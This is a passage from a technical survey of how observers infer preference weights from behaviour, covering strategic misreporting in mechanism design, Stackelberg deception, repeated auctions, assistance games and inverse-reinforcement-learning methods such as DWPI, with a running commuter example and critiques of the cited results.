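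But the money goes on taxi rides that the traveller didn't want. A traveller with a weight of 0.64 gives up 33.6 on solo rides and gains 40 from the shared ones, while Y loses 37.5. Together they gain 2.5 from the switch if the solo rides are left out, but lose 31.1 when they are included. A charge would have led to the same decision without wasting anything, since whoever received the money could still use it.

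*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a principal decides whether to approve something on the basis of an agent's report. A truthful mechanism with the same outcome always exists, but it must charge the agent for approval, which the principal's original rules do not. Under those rules, the agent reports honestly only if the principal ignores the reports, so a principal who uses them will get inflated ones. This need not lower welfare, because a principal who expects the inflation can often decide as well as one with no restrictions on the rules. Similarly, a planner who doesn't take X's taxi ride at face value can still learn something true from it.

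This argument has one apparent exception, which arises when some types of agent can't imitate others. The usual revelation principle assumes that they all can, and *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) explains that it can fail otherwise. Suppose three travellers would naturally take zero, one and two solo taxis a week, and each can afford at most one more than that. The planner wants to give the shared taxi to the second and third travellers only. If one solo ride is enough to qualify, the first traveller will take one to imitate the second. If the planner requires two, the second traveller will take an extra ride to qualify, but the first can't afford two. The planner can therefore separate the travellers correctly only with a rule that makes the second one exaggerate.

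Including the cost of misleading behaviour in the mechanism deals with this case. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) shows that Roger Myerson's broader 1982 version of the principle still holds when misreporting is costly. In Myerson's version, the planner can also tell agents what to do. The second traveller could honestly report a habit of one taxi a week, and the planner could then require two. So watching agents can work better than asking them when some lies are costly or impossible, but no better than asking them and also requiring the same costly actions.

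### Agents with no reason to pretend

If X doesn't know that the planner is watching, X takes the train and the planner can use the 4/7 threshold. X may also know about the planner and still act honestly, for either of two reasons.

X may be impatient and value each trip at a fraction δ of the one before it. Even if the shared trips continue forever, they are worth only 2.5δ/(1 − δ) to X at the time of the solo ride. If δ is below 0.64, this is less than 4.5 and X takes the train.

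X may also have too little influence to matter. In a group of 50 travellers with the same fares and times per person, X's pretence moves the mean weight by only 0.01. With ten shared trips to come, the pretence is worthwhile only if it has more than an 18% chance of changing the decision. A single driver has even less effect on a toll that a city sets from total traffic. A large group protects the planner only because misleading behaviour requires a sacrifice. A false report requires none, so any chance of changing the decision makes it worthwhile.

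### Followers who imitate another type

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be random, and a follower sees it and responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's utility function can learn about it by watching how the follower responds to different commitments. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if the follower acts throughout as though it had a different utility function.

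In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher chooses one to attack. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely. The ranger's best plan against type A is to patrol the first area three-quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 and the poacher 0. The best plan against type B is to divide the time equally, which gives the ranger 0. If a type-A poacher always behaves like type B, the ranger can't tell the types apart and divides the time equally against both. The type-A poacher then gets 1 instead of 0, and the ranger gets 0 against either type.

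The ranger can prevent this while giving up almost nothing. With patrols divided equally, type B does equally well attacking either area, so a tiny change in the patrols makes it attack the second area instead of the first. This lowers the ranger's average payoff by 0.005 when the poacher really is type B. The method works because an imitator has to do everything the other type would do, so a type-A poacher imitating type B would now have to attack the second area too, for a payoff of −1/3. (Gan and colleagues give this as −1, which doesn't match the payoffs in their example.) Both types now behave honestly, and the ranger's average payoff is 0.2475.

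In the general model, the leader knows the possible types and how likely each is, and publishes a menu that lists a strategy for every type the follower might appear to be. Gan and colleagues prove that a menu that makes honesty best for every type always exists, and that the best such menu gives the leader at least as much as any single strategy used against all types. But with k types, no fast algorithm for finding this menu can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best possible result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the leader may choose at random between several responses to each type, a computer can find the best truthful menu in polynomial time. Random menus can also give the leader more. In an example with three types of poacher, the ranger gets 2/3 with a random menu and at most 1/3 without one.

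Ignoring imitation can reduce the leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. But imitation can also help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner moves first, an honest follower would always defect, so the leader defects too and each gets −2. If the follower convincingly acts as though it likes mutual cooperation, both cooperate and each gets −1.

Gan and colleagues also simulated games with random payoffs. A leader who naively believed a follower imitating another type usually did almost as well as one who faced an honest follower. The losses grew with the number of possible types and were clearest when some types had interests more opposed to the leader's than others did. These average results are somewhat reassuring for a planner who faces no particular adversary, but less so for a ranger, because poachers' interests are inherently opposed to the ranger's.

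Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, remove the limit on which utility functions the follower can imitate. They prove that the follower can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least her *maximin* payoff, the most she could guarantee herself against a follower who only wanted to harm her. The follower can find its best such outcome in polynomial time. In one of their examples, an honest follower gets α, which can be close to zero, and the leader gets 1 − α. A deceptive follower can get 1 and leave the leader with 0, so the leader can gain nothing from her observations.

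The follower in this result has two advantages over a commuter. Only the final outcome counts, so the follower loses nothing by acting out the false utility function while the leader is learning. The follower can also claim any payoffs, whereas someone with linear preferences over public return vectors can only imitate another weight. Even with these advantages, a follower can do little harm to a leader who has a safe option. If Y has to choose first in the commuting game, taking the train gives Y −6.25 whatever X does, which is also the most Y could get.

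Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem on language-model labellers is about the same kind of lie. They define a dishonest labeller as one who adopts false coefficients and uses them to answer every comparison. Their guarantee doesn't cover labellers who look at each pair of answers before deciding whether to lie about it.

Leaders can mislead followers as well. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower learns from experience which action gives the highest payoff, and the leader influences that experience through her own play. In games whose payoffs meet three conditions, a deceptive leader gets a strictly higher total payoff than she could from the best fixed commitment against a fully rational follower. The paper doesn't claim this for every game.

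### Buyers who wait for lower prices

Websites sell advertising space in automated auctions, many of which attract only one bidder. The seller's minimum price then determines what that bidder pays, so the seller wants to learn how much the bidder values the space. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) models a seller who offers the same buyer one item in each of T rounds, at a price between 0 and 1, and sees only whether the buyer accepts.

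Ordinary learning algorithms do badly here because they look for the price that would have earned the most given the buyer's past answers. If a buyer accepts only very low prices, those prices are the most profitable ones in the data, and an algorithm that learns faster reaches them sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore measure *strategic regret*, the revenue the seller loses compared with charging an honest buyer the best fixed price.

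Whether the seller can keep this loss small depends on the buyer's patience. Suppose the buyer multiplies the benefit from round t by γ^(t−1). The sum of these factors, T_γ, is roughly the number of rounds the buyer cares about, and for γ = 0.9 it is about 10. If the buyer's value never changes, the seller can start at a price of 1 and cut it by a small fixed percentage after each refusal. A buyer who waits for a lower price goes without the item in the meantime, so an impatient buyer soon accepts. The seller's regret is at most proportional to T_γ√T. If the buyer values the item at 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound over a million rounds is about 20,700, or 4% of what an honest buyer would pay.

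A second algorithm handles values that vary randomly from round to round. It alternates between testing a fixed list of prices and charging the one that did best in the latest test. The buyer has no reason to lie while the seller is charging the chosen price, because those answers don't affect later prices. Longer tests cost the seller revenue but also make lying more expensive for the buyer, much as more solo trips did for X.

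No algorithm can guarantee low regret unless the buyer is impatient. Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least proportional to T_γ. If the buyer cares equally about all rounds, T_γ equals T and the seller loses a constant share of the revenue however long the relationship lasts. The seller's own patience doesn't help. X and the planner might well be equally patient about a daily commute, in which case these results don't guarantee that the planner will do well by learning from X.

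Learning preferences is much easier when a new buyer arrives in each round, because nobody gains by lying if the price depends only on what earlier buyers did. A railway could use today's passengers' choices to set fares for different passengers tomorrow, but a planner who wants to know the weight X puts on an objective to choose for X cannot do this.

*Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2014) studies the version closest to the commuters. Every item has attributes that both sides can see, such as the type of web page and the time of day. The buyer has a private weight for each attribute and values the item at the weighted sum, w·x, so utility is linear in a known vector. Their algorithm keeps regret to the order of T^(2/3), and they extend it to auctions with several buyers. The buyer must still be impatient, because the problem in the 2013 paper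 is the special case in which every item has the same attributes.

Later work improved the bounds and dealt with more realistic markets. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no algorithm in a broad family that includes the price-cutting algorithm can have regret below order √T. It also provides a better algorithm, designed to deter buyers from refusing prices they would be glad to pay. Its regret is within a factor of about log T of the theoretical minimum.

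*Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (2020) considers several buyers with private preference vectors in repeated second-price auctions. In a single auction of this kind, a buyer can do no better than bid their true value. This may no longer hold if the seller uses the bids to set future minimum prices, because a low bid now can lower the price later. Similarly, if the planner in the commuters' VCG mechanism used Y's reported value to set next month's charges, Y would have a reason to understate it.

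The policy in *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* (2019) occasionally picks one buyer at random and excludes all the others from that auction. The seller announces this in advance. A buyer who bids too low then risks losing an item that no rival could have taken, so the buyer loses more by lying.

These bounds all measure the seller's revenue, not how much the seller learns about the buyer's preferences. Under the price-cutting algorithm, the price stays fixed once a buyer accepts it. The seller then knows only that the buyer's value is at least that high, and has no need to find out more.

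### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

In an *assistance game*, a robot and a person want the same result, but the robot has to infer the person's utility function from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people. The robot first watches each of them do some work, then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. Since they may want different things, each of them may gain by misleading the robot. If people care much less about the work itself than about what the robot does later, their demonstrations are effectively votes, and Gibbard's impossibility theorems apply.

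Fickinger and colleagues tested a common inference method with two simulated people who moved around a small grid containing three features. The first person valued the first two features but not the third. This person's best demonstration was honest when the second person cared only about the first feature, but the best one the researchers found was misleading when the second person cared only about the third. Later that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that for this type of inference a computer can work out the most effective demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect against misleading demonstrations.

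The second paper then asks how much the work has to matter before people become honest. Suppose the demonstration and the robot's action are each a single choice with a reward between 0 and M, and a person gives the demonstration β times as much weight as the robot's action. If rewards are whole numbers, choosing anything but a favourite option costs the person at least β, and the robot's action can repay at most M. Whenever β is greater than M, honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, whatever rule the robot uses. If rewards can be fractions, the condition is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. (Fickinger and colleagues state both conditions for sequences of T steps, with M as the limit for one step. But a robot that acts for T steps can repay up to MT, so longer sequences need a larger β.)

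This escapes the impossibility theorem because people now care about their own demonstrations as well as the final outcome. The condition depends heavily on γ. X loses 4.5 on each misleading solo trip, so six solo trips are enough to keep X honest before ten shared ones, if the planner again requires a taxi every time. A traveller with a weight of 0.58 is nearly indifferent between modes when travelling alone. By pretending, this traveller loses only 0.3 per solo trip and gains 5.5 per shared trip, so the planner would have to watch 184 solo trips. No fixed number of demonstrations keeps everyone honest if some people can be arbitrarily close to indifferent.

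Even a weaker stake reduces the problem. Suppose three people choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for this person's second and third choices. An honest vote leads to a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice is worth 0.4. If voting means actually performing the option once, honesty brings 0.5 + 0.33 and the lie only 0.4 + 0.4, so the person votes honestly. When each person's values add up to one, Fickinger and colleagues find that a third of all possible utility functions give some reason to lie in an ordinary vote, and only a ninth do when the demonstration counts as much as the result. (The July paper says that demonstrating removes the reason to lie for a ninth of them, but the figures in the later paper imply two-ninths.)

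More demonstrations also encourage honesty. According to a theorem in the July paper, if this person makes more than 50 demonstrations before the robot acts once, any plan that is honest less than 90% of the time is worse than complete honesty. In the later paper's grid simulation, the potential liar became honest once β was above about 100, and total welfare rose significantly. The drawback is that people pursue their own goals during the demonstrations, while the robot waits to do what is best for the group.

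A robot may still learn too little from honest demonstrations. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people benefit from each option only once, so that they work down their lists and reveal a full ranking. With m options, the best possible total welfare is then at most on the order of √(m log m) times the robot's expected total.

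Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users taught to make racist remarks in less than a day. Anonymous users could send it whatever they liked without consequences for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. This claim fits their theory, but nobody has tested it.

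### Watched by someone who wants to help

Being watched can also make behaviour more informative. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) compared people performing a task with people teaching it. The teachers changed their behaviour in the ways a model of good teaching predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume that nobody is teaching, also learned more from the teachers.

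Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported a related theoretical result in the same year. When a robot serves one person and both know it, acting as they would alone is not, in general, the person's best strategy, because a less efficient action may teach the robot more. Observers usually assume that each action is the best one available, and this can therefore be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to hide its goals.

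*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also questions whether the observer needs the true utility function, and argues that an estimate should be judged by how well the observer does in the game when relying on it. Its method chooses which interactions to observe in order to reduce the uncertainties that affect the observer's performance, and has guarantees that hold with a limited amount of data. Like most inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes that agents act approximately optimally. An agent who consistently imitates another type also satisfies this assumption, because its actions are optimal for the utility function it is imitating.

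An observer often won't know whether an agent is unaware, teaching or pretending, and the conclusions can differ a great deal depending on which is true. If X takes a taxi alone without knowing about the planner, X's weight is below 0.57, but if X knows and expects ten shared trips, the weight could be as high as 0.77.

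## Simulations: recovering preference weights from demonstrations

When someone chooses between two modes of travel, a single inequality gives the weights that fit the choice. But a walk through a simulated town with moving cars involves dozens of small decisions, and even an observer who knew the walker's weights would need a program to learn the best route. Since 2018, several groups have written programs that search for the weights.

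In the usual version of the task, the observer knows the objectives, has a simulator of the environment, and assumes that utility is linear. The observer sees the return vector of a *demonstration*, a recorded run of somebody's behaviour. The demonstrator does not adjust this behaviour for the observer.

### From return vectors back to weights

Two of the earlier methods work by trial and error. The *projection method*, which Akiko Ikenaga and Sachiyo Arai proposed in 2018, starts from random weights, trains an agent to do as well as possible at those weights, and compares the agent's average return vector with the demonstrator's. If they differ, it tries other weights and trains again. *Multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning*, which Naoya Takayama and Arai applied to the task in 2022, uses the difference to decide which way to move. In each of N rounds it changes the weight on objective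 n by the rule

w_n ← w_n · (1 + √(2 ln k / N))^−(μ_n − μ*_n),

where k is the number of objectives, μ_n is the agent's average return on objective n and μ*_n is the demonstrator's.

Suppose the demonstrator is X, travelling alone by train, and the search starts at a weight of 0.5 on cost with N = 100. An agent with that weight takes a taxi, so it spends 15 more than X and saves 20 units of time. The rule multiplies the weight on cost by 5.3 and the weight on time by 0.11, which makes the weight on cost 0.98 after rescaling. An agent trained for that weight takes the train, as X did, and the search stops. X's true weight is 0.7, but we can infer only that it is above 4/7 from one solo trip.

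Both methods train a new agent in every round and start again for every new demonstrator. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, move the training to the beginning. Their method, dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), has four steps:

1. Train one agent that takes preference weights as an input, so that it can act well for any weights.
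2. Sample many sets of weights, let the agent act on each, and record the return vectors.
3. Add noise to three quarters of the return vectors in the form of wasted time steps, to imitate people who know where they want to go but not the quickest way there.
4. Train a neural network to predict the weights from the return vector, by minimising the squared error.

The observer then averages the demonstrator's return vectors and gives the result to the network, which estimates the weights in less than a second.

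In small environments, the agent in the first step is a set of action-value tables, one for each set of weights. With two objectives and weights spaced 0.01 apart, there are 101 tables, but with six objectives there would be about 97 million. For larger environments, Lu and colleagues therefore use a single neural network that takes the weights and the agent's situation as input.

On the solo commute, the agent takes the taxi at every weight up to 0.57 and the train from 0.58 upwards. The prediction network is therefore trained on the same return vector, (−5, −30), paired with every weight from 0.58 to 1. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts their average, 0.79. Without noise, DWPI learns the same midpoint rule that the planner used to judge X's solo trip.

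This estimate predicts solo trips correctly for both X and Y, but it wrongly implies that Y would accept a shared taxi.

### Treasure, traffic and coloured items

Lu and colleagues compared DWPI with the two older methods in three small simulated worlds. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses among ten treasures and loses a point for every time step. This world has two objectives and a known Pareto front, so the researchers could calculate which weights lead to each treasure.

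The other two worlds have more objectives, and their Pareto fronts are unknown. In Traffic, an agent fetches two items while cars move about at random. Its five objectives are time, items, traffic violations, collisions and bumping into walls. In Item Gathering, an agent collects green, red and yellow items alongside a second agent that wants only red ones. The first agent has six objectives, one of which is the number of red items the second agent gets. Each of these worlds has four test cases with typical preference weights, such as an "always safe" walker or a "generous" collector.

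In the treasure world, an estimate counts as correct if it lies in the range that leads to the demonstrated treasure. DWPI was correct for all ten treasures, with or without wasted steps in the demonstrations. The projection method scored 80% on optimal demonstrations and 90% on wasteful ones, while multiplicative weights scored 90% on optimal demonstrations and 80% on wasteful ones. The table of estimates shows three misses for multiplicative weights on wasteful demonstrations, which would make that score 70%. With ten treasures, a gap of ten percentage points is a difference of one treasure. DWPI's estimates are close to the middle of each range, as expected from the commuter example. For instance, the last treasure is best for any weight on treasure from 0.51 to 1, and DWPI's estimate is 0.75.

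For the other two worlds, Lu and colleagues report how much DWPI reduces three kinds of error. *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far apart the true and estimated weights are as probability distributions. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding weights. The utility gap is the difference in average utility between 100 rounds the trained agent plays with the true weights and 100 it plays with the estimated ones. In each cell below, the first figure is for optimal demonstrations and the second for wasteful ones.

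| Reduction in error (%) | Traffic, against projection | Traffic, against multiplicative weights | Item Gathering, against projection | Item Gathering, against multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 90.8 / 89.6 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 98.0 / 96.9 | 99.1 / 99.3 |
| Mean squared error | 97.7 / 94.1 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 85.9 / 83.8 | 98.1 / 98.9 |
| Utility gap | 60.6 / 71.9 | 98.9 / 90.6 | 90.7 / 99.9 | 82.6 / 94.5 |

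DWPI also took 71 to 77% less time than the older methods in the treasure world, about 30% less in Item Gathering and 16% less in Traffic. The time saved grows with the number of demonstrators, because the older methods start from scratch for each one.

The percentage improvement over multiplicative weights is weak evidence that the better method is good, because multiplicative weights failed in most of the tests in these two worlds. In 14 of the 16, it put at least 98% of the weight on time, which never had more than 12% of the true weight. In the commuter example, large differences in raw returns pushed the weight from 0.5 to 0.98 in one round. Something similar probably happened here, because time steps run to larger numbers than items or collisions.

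The error measures favour DWPI in a second way. Both older methods stop at any weights that reproduce the demonstrator's returns, as the search for X's weight did at 0.98, whereas DWPI aims for the middle of the range of such weights. Squared error therefore penalises the older methods even when their weights lead to the same behaviour. The utility gap does not, so it is the fairest of the three measures.

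Some of DWPI's estimates for Item Gathering are less accurate than the averages suggest. The cooperative collector's true weights are 0.30 on red items and 0.15 each on green and yellow, but from optimal demonstrations DWPI estimated 0.07 for red and 0.28 for each of the others. Its estimates for the cooperative, fair and generous collectors are almost identical, although their true weights on red are 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11. The 85.9% reduction in squared error appears to be an average of four reductions, and recalculating them from the printed weights gives only about 52% for the cooperative collector. Either the three collectors ended up with similar totals, in which case no method that uses only totals could distinguish them, or the network failed to distinguish them.

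DWPI doesn't estimate whether these collectors want the other agent to succeed, which is the most important fact about them for anyone modeling an opponent. The competitive and cooperative collectors have the same six non-negative weights, and the trained agent receives a separate flag indicating whether the last weight counts for or against the other player.

### The planned opponent

In the short doctoral paper *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, Lu (2023) planned two tests of whether inferring a rival's preference weights helps an agent against that rival. One would use Wolfpack, a game in which two predators chase a prey and a capture counts as cooperative if the predators are close together. The other would use a version of Item Gathering with two learning agents. In each game, two ordinary agents would play first, and then an ordinary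 agent would face one that could infer its weights. Lu also planned to extend the method to non-linear utility functions.

The group's *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) applied DWPI to households that trade off cost against comfort. Another of the group's papers, *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses demonstrations to help an agent learn faster. The journal version of the original study, *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024), returns to the same three worlds and keeps linear weights. None of these papers reports results from the planned tests, if those took place.

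The journal version makes the demonstrators' mistakes more realistic. It lets the trained agent sometimes choose its second- or third-best action, with probabilities that depend on each action's estimated value, instead of adding wasted steps afterwards. Half of the training demonstrations contain such mistakes. Each test averages the returns of 100 demonstrations, far more than most observers would get from someone whose preferences and circumstances stayed the same.

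The paper also offers a proof that the approach is correct, based on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem isn't enough to prove this, because a return vector usually fits a range of weights, so there is no single function from returns to weights until somebody decides which weight in the range to report. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. Lu and colleagues deal with the ambiguity in the weights by accepting any estimate that leads to the same behaviour as the true weights.

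All of these tests favour DWPI because the demonstrations come from the same kind of trained agent that produced the training data, and contain the kinds of mistakes the network has already seen. High accuracy therefore shows that the network can infer the preference weights behind simulated behaviour, but not that it would work on people, whose habits the simulator may get wrong. Lu and colleagues named real human demonstrations as a goal in 2023.

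It also doesn't address agents who mislead. X's solo taxi ride would mislead the network just as it misled the planner. Averaging over many trips removes random mistakes but not X's deception, which biases every trip in the same direction. The method assumes that a demonstrator's average return depends only on its weights and the environment, and a strategic demonstrator breaks that assumption. A designer could train the network on misleading demonstrations too, but would first have to know what the demonstrator hoped to gain from the observer.

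### Several demonstrators in one data set

A city that studies its travellers would have data on thousands of trips by people with different preference weights, and often wouldn't know who made which trip. The travellers would also face shared constraints, such as closed roads. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate the weights from the constraints. They assume that the travellers fall into a few types, each with its own weights, and that all obey the same constraints.

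The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each trip came from each type, given the current weights. It then adjusts each type's weights to make the trips assigned to that type more probable. After each round, it checks the places that nobody visited and marks one as forbidden if doing so makes the observed trips sufficiently more likely.

The test used a six-by-six grid of grass, rock, water and ordinary ground. One type of traveller liked grass, the other liked rock, and neither could enter water. The algorithm received 20 shuffled, unlabelled trips, ten from each type. It recovered two distinct sets of preferences and correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares as forbidden because no one had entered them. A city could similarly conclude that taxis were forbidden if every traveller in its records preferred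 the train.

Shah and colleagues report better predictions than existing methods with a similar amount of computation. Their travellers chose routes at random, with better routes exponentially more likely, exactly as the algorithm assumes, so this too is a best case. As in the DWPI studies, none of the travellers had a motive to mislead.

Preferences may also change between trips. In *Learning What Matters Now*, an agent keeps a probability distribution over hidden weights and updates it from recent return vectors. In simulated queues, mazes and control tasks, this agent did better than agents with fixed weights after priorities changed suddenly.

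### Asking instead of watching

A cooperative user can answer questions, and the observer can choose the most informative ones. In 2018, Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues compared asking users to choose between two outcomes, rank several, or sort them into groups. They modelled the user's utility with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can fit curves of almost any shape, so the utility function didn't have to be linear. Ranking and sorting gave better results than pairwise choices, and participants liked ranking most.

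Assuming linear weights, Han Shao and colleagues proved in 2023 that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy (a complete plan of action) for a user with a number of questions that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. For each question, the algorithm chooses two policies or two small sets of example trips for the user to compare. An observer of demonstrations usually can't choose the options.

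In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) use both approaches in one system. Their robot searches simulated houses for objects, and users differ in how much they care about speed, thorough exploration and safety. As in DWPI, the researchers first train a single agent that takes weights as input. They then estimate a user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons between recorded trips, or a written instruction that a language model translates into numbers.

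For demonstrations, the system searches for the weights under which the trained agent would have been most likely to take the same actions. This uses every step of the trip, whereas DWPI uses only the totals. Comparisons still gave the best results overall. The method was 17.8% more effective in the human evaluation when users compared groups of trips instead of single ones, because one group might consist entirely of careful trips and the other of fast ones. An older method, MORAL, which Oliehoek and Siebert developed with colleagues, first learns from several experts' demonstrations and then uses answers to comparison questions to settle how to weigh them.

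Methods that ask questions rely on the user's goodwill even more than demonstrations do, because a false answer costs nothing.

### When the objectives are unknown too

Several recent papers use comparisons to learn the payoffs themselves. They differ in who supplies the weights.

Cherukuri and Lala assume that the person applies hidden weights before answering. Besides bounding the number of comparisons, they claim that no algorithm can improve on the bound's dependence on the number of objectives and the permitted error. They say they aim to recover unknown reward vectors, but in their main theorem they take the differences between return vectors as given and estimate the weights by logistic regression. The theorem therefore fits the commuters' problem, where fares and times are public, better than the harder problem of recovering unknown reward vectors.

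Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the task by starting with known weights and learning the rewards. A teacher receives a set of weights with each question and says which of two short stretches of behaviour is better under them. The method learns a reward for each objective from the teacher's answers. Mu and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards agree perfectly with the teacher, an agent that maximises them is also optimal by the teacher's standards. In simulated energy management and motorway driving, their agent did better than one trained on the true rewards. The learned rewards were presumably easier to train on, since they can't contain better information about the goal than the true rewards do. The method does not infer private weights, because the teacher is given the weights.

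*LEMUR (2026)* learns objectives from several teachers whose preferences conflict. It outperformed methods that merge the teachers' answers into one reward, and it still worked when the answers contained errors. Most of its teachers were scripts. The paper includes a trial with real people but leaves a larger one with independent participants to future work.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people can always choose. An expert who sees two trips may prefer one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" answers, which earlier methods usually discard, as evidence of a conflict between objectives.

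The model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With two objectives, let δ be the vector of differences in utility between the trips. The score for preferring the first trip is the mean of δ, and the score for preferring the second is the negative of that. "Equally good" has a fixed score α. "Incomparable" scores γ√2 times the standard deviation of δ, plus a constant β, so it becomes more likely as the gap between the two differences grows.

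Suppose γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0, and the commuters' payoffs serve as utilities. A shared taxi is 10 better on cost than a taxi alone and equal on time. The expert prefers the shared taxi with probability 80% and calls the two incomparable with probability 18%. The shared taxi is 5 worse on cost than the train and 20 better on time, and the probability that the expert calls these two incomparable rises to 79%.

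This realism makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a *convex* error function, one where a search that always moves downhill can't get stuck short of the best answer. So their bound on the error includes a part that doesn't shrink as the data grow. The model also doesn't include a private weight like X's. If an expert calls the taxi and the train incomparable, we learn that cost and time conflict, but not which trip to book.

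## Simulations: learning agents that model or announce preferences

Unlike the demonstrators in those experiments, two agents that learn by playing against each other have a stake in what their opponent concludes about them, because each one's result depends on what the other comes to expect.

### Predicting how a rival will learn

In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) ran what they describe as the first study of opponent modelling among agents with several objectives and non-linear utilities. Two programs play a small game 3,000 times, and in each round both receive the same pair of payoffs. They have the same utility functions as the players in the earlier game without an equilibrium. The first player's utility is the sum of the squares of its two average payoffs, and the second player's is the product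 of its two average payoffs. After each round the players see both actions and the payoffs, but neither knows the other's utility function.

The simplest learner ignores its opponent. It keeps a running estimate Q(a) of the average payoff vector that each of its actions brings. If it plays action a with probability π(a), it values its current strategy at

J = u(Σ π(a) Q(a)),

and after each round it shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction that raises J. A second learner also counts the opponent's actions over 100 rounds in which both strategies stay fixed, and works out its best adjustment against those frequencies.

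The most elaborate learners try to predict how the opponent will next adjust its strategy. An opponent that learns adjusts in whatever direction raises its own utility, but the learners can't calculate that direction without knowing its utility function. They therefore fit a Gaussian process, the flexible curve-fitting method that Zintgraf's group used on people's utilities, to the last 50 adjustments they observed. They then respond to the strategy they expect the opponent to have next.

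They estimate the opponent's direction of learning, which depends on its utility function but contains much less information than the whole function. If payoffs are public, an observer could still infer something about the function from this direction. A player who shifts from one action to another shows that, at the current average, it values its gain on one objective more than its loss on the other. This is the same kind of inequality that X's trips provide, though the researchers don't use it this way.

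| Game | Actions per player | Equilibria under SER | Utilities of first and second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | One | 10 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 | Two | 17 and 4, or 13 and 6 |
| 3 | 3 | Three | 17 and 4, 13 and 6, or 10 and 3 |
| 4 | 2 | None | – |
| 5 | 3 | None | – |

Game 5 is the earlier example in which one player keeps upsetting the balance that the other restores. In games 2 and 3 the players want different equilibria. (Strictly speaking, the outcome worth 17 and 4 is only approximately stable. In game 2, the second player can raise its utility from 4 to about 4.08 by playing its other action one time in six.)

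In the first three games, most pairs of learners found an equilibrium and avoided the poor one in game 3. Modelling the opponent helped most when only one player did it, and in games 2 and 3 that player's favourite equilibrium then came up more often. Predicting the opponent's adjustments usually helped little more than counting its actions. A version of one predictive learner that knew the opponent's utility function reached the good equilibria at least 98% of the time, and the version without that knowledge behaved almost identically. Observing the opponent was therefore nearly as useful as knowing its utility function in games this small, against an opponent that keeps its strategy fixed for 100 rounds at a time.

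Games 4 and 5 have no equilibrium. The simpler learners mostly ended on pairs of actions with payoffs of (2, 2). But in game 5, with one type of predictive learner, the first player divided its time about equally between "left" and "right" while the second played "middle", so the payoffs were (3, 1) about half the time and (1, 3) the rest. Rădulescu and colleagues call this a compromise and point out that it resembles a correlated equilibrium reached without a mediator.

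It is a compromise only if the first player judges the "left" rounds and the "right" rounds separately, which makes each set worth 10. The overall average is again (2, 2). The two numbers in every payoff in these games add up to 4, so the players' interests are directly opposed. An average of (2, 2) is the best possible for the second player and the worst for the first. By the criterion the learners were maximising, the first player did no better than with the simpler methods.

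### Announcing a move

In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022), players with the same two utility functions communicate before they act. In each round one player, the leader, announces either its next action or the probabilities with which it will choose each action, and must then act accordingly. The follower responds, and the two swap roles in the next round. Despite the paper's title, neither player announces a weight or a utility function.

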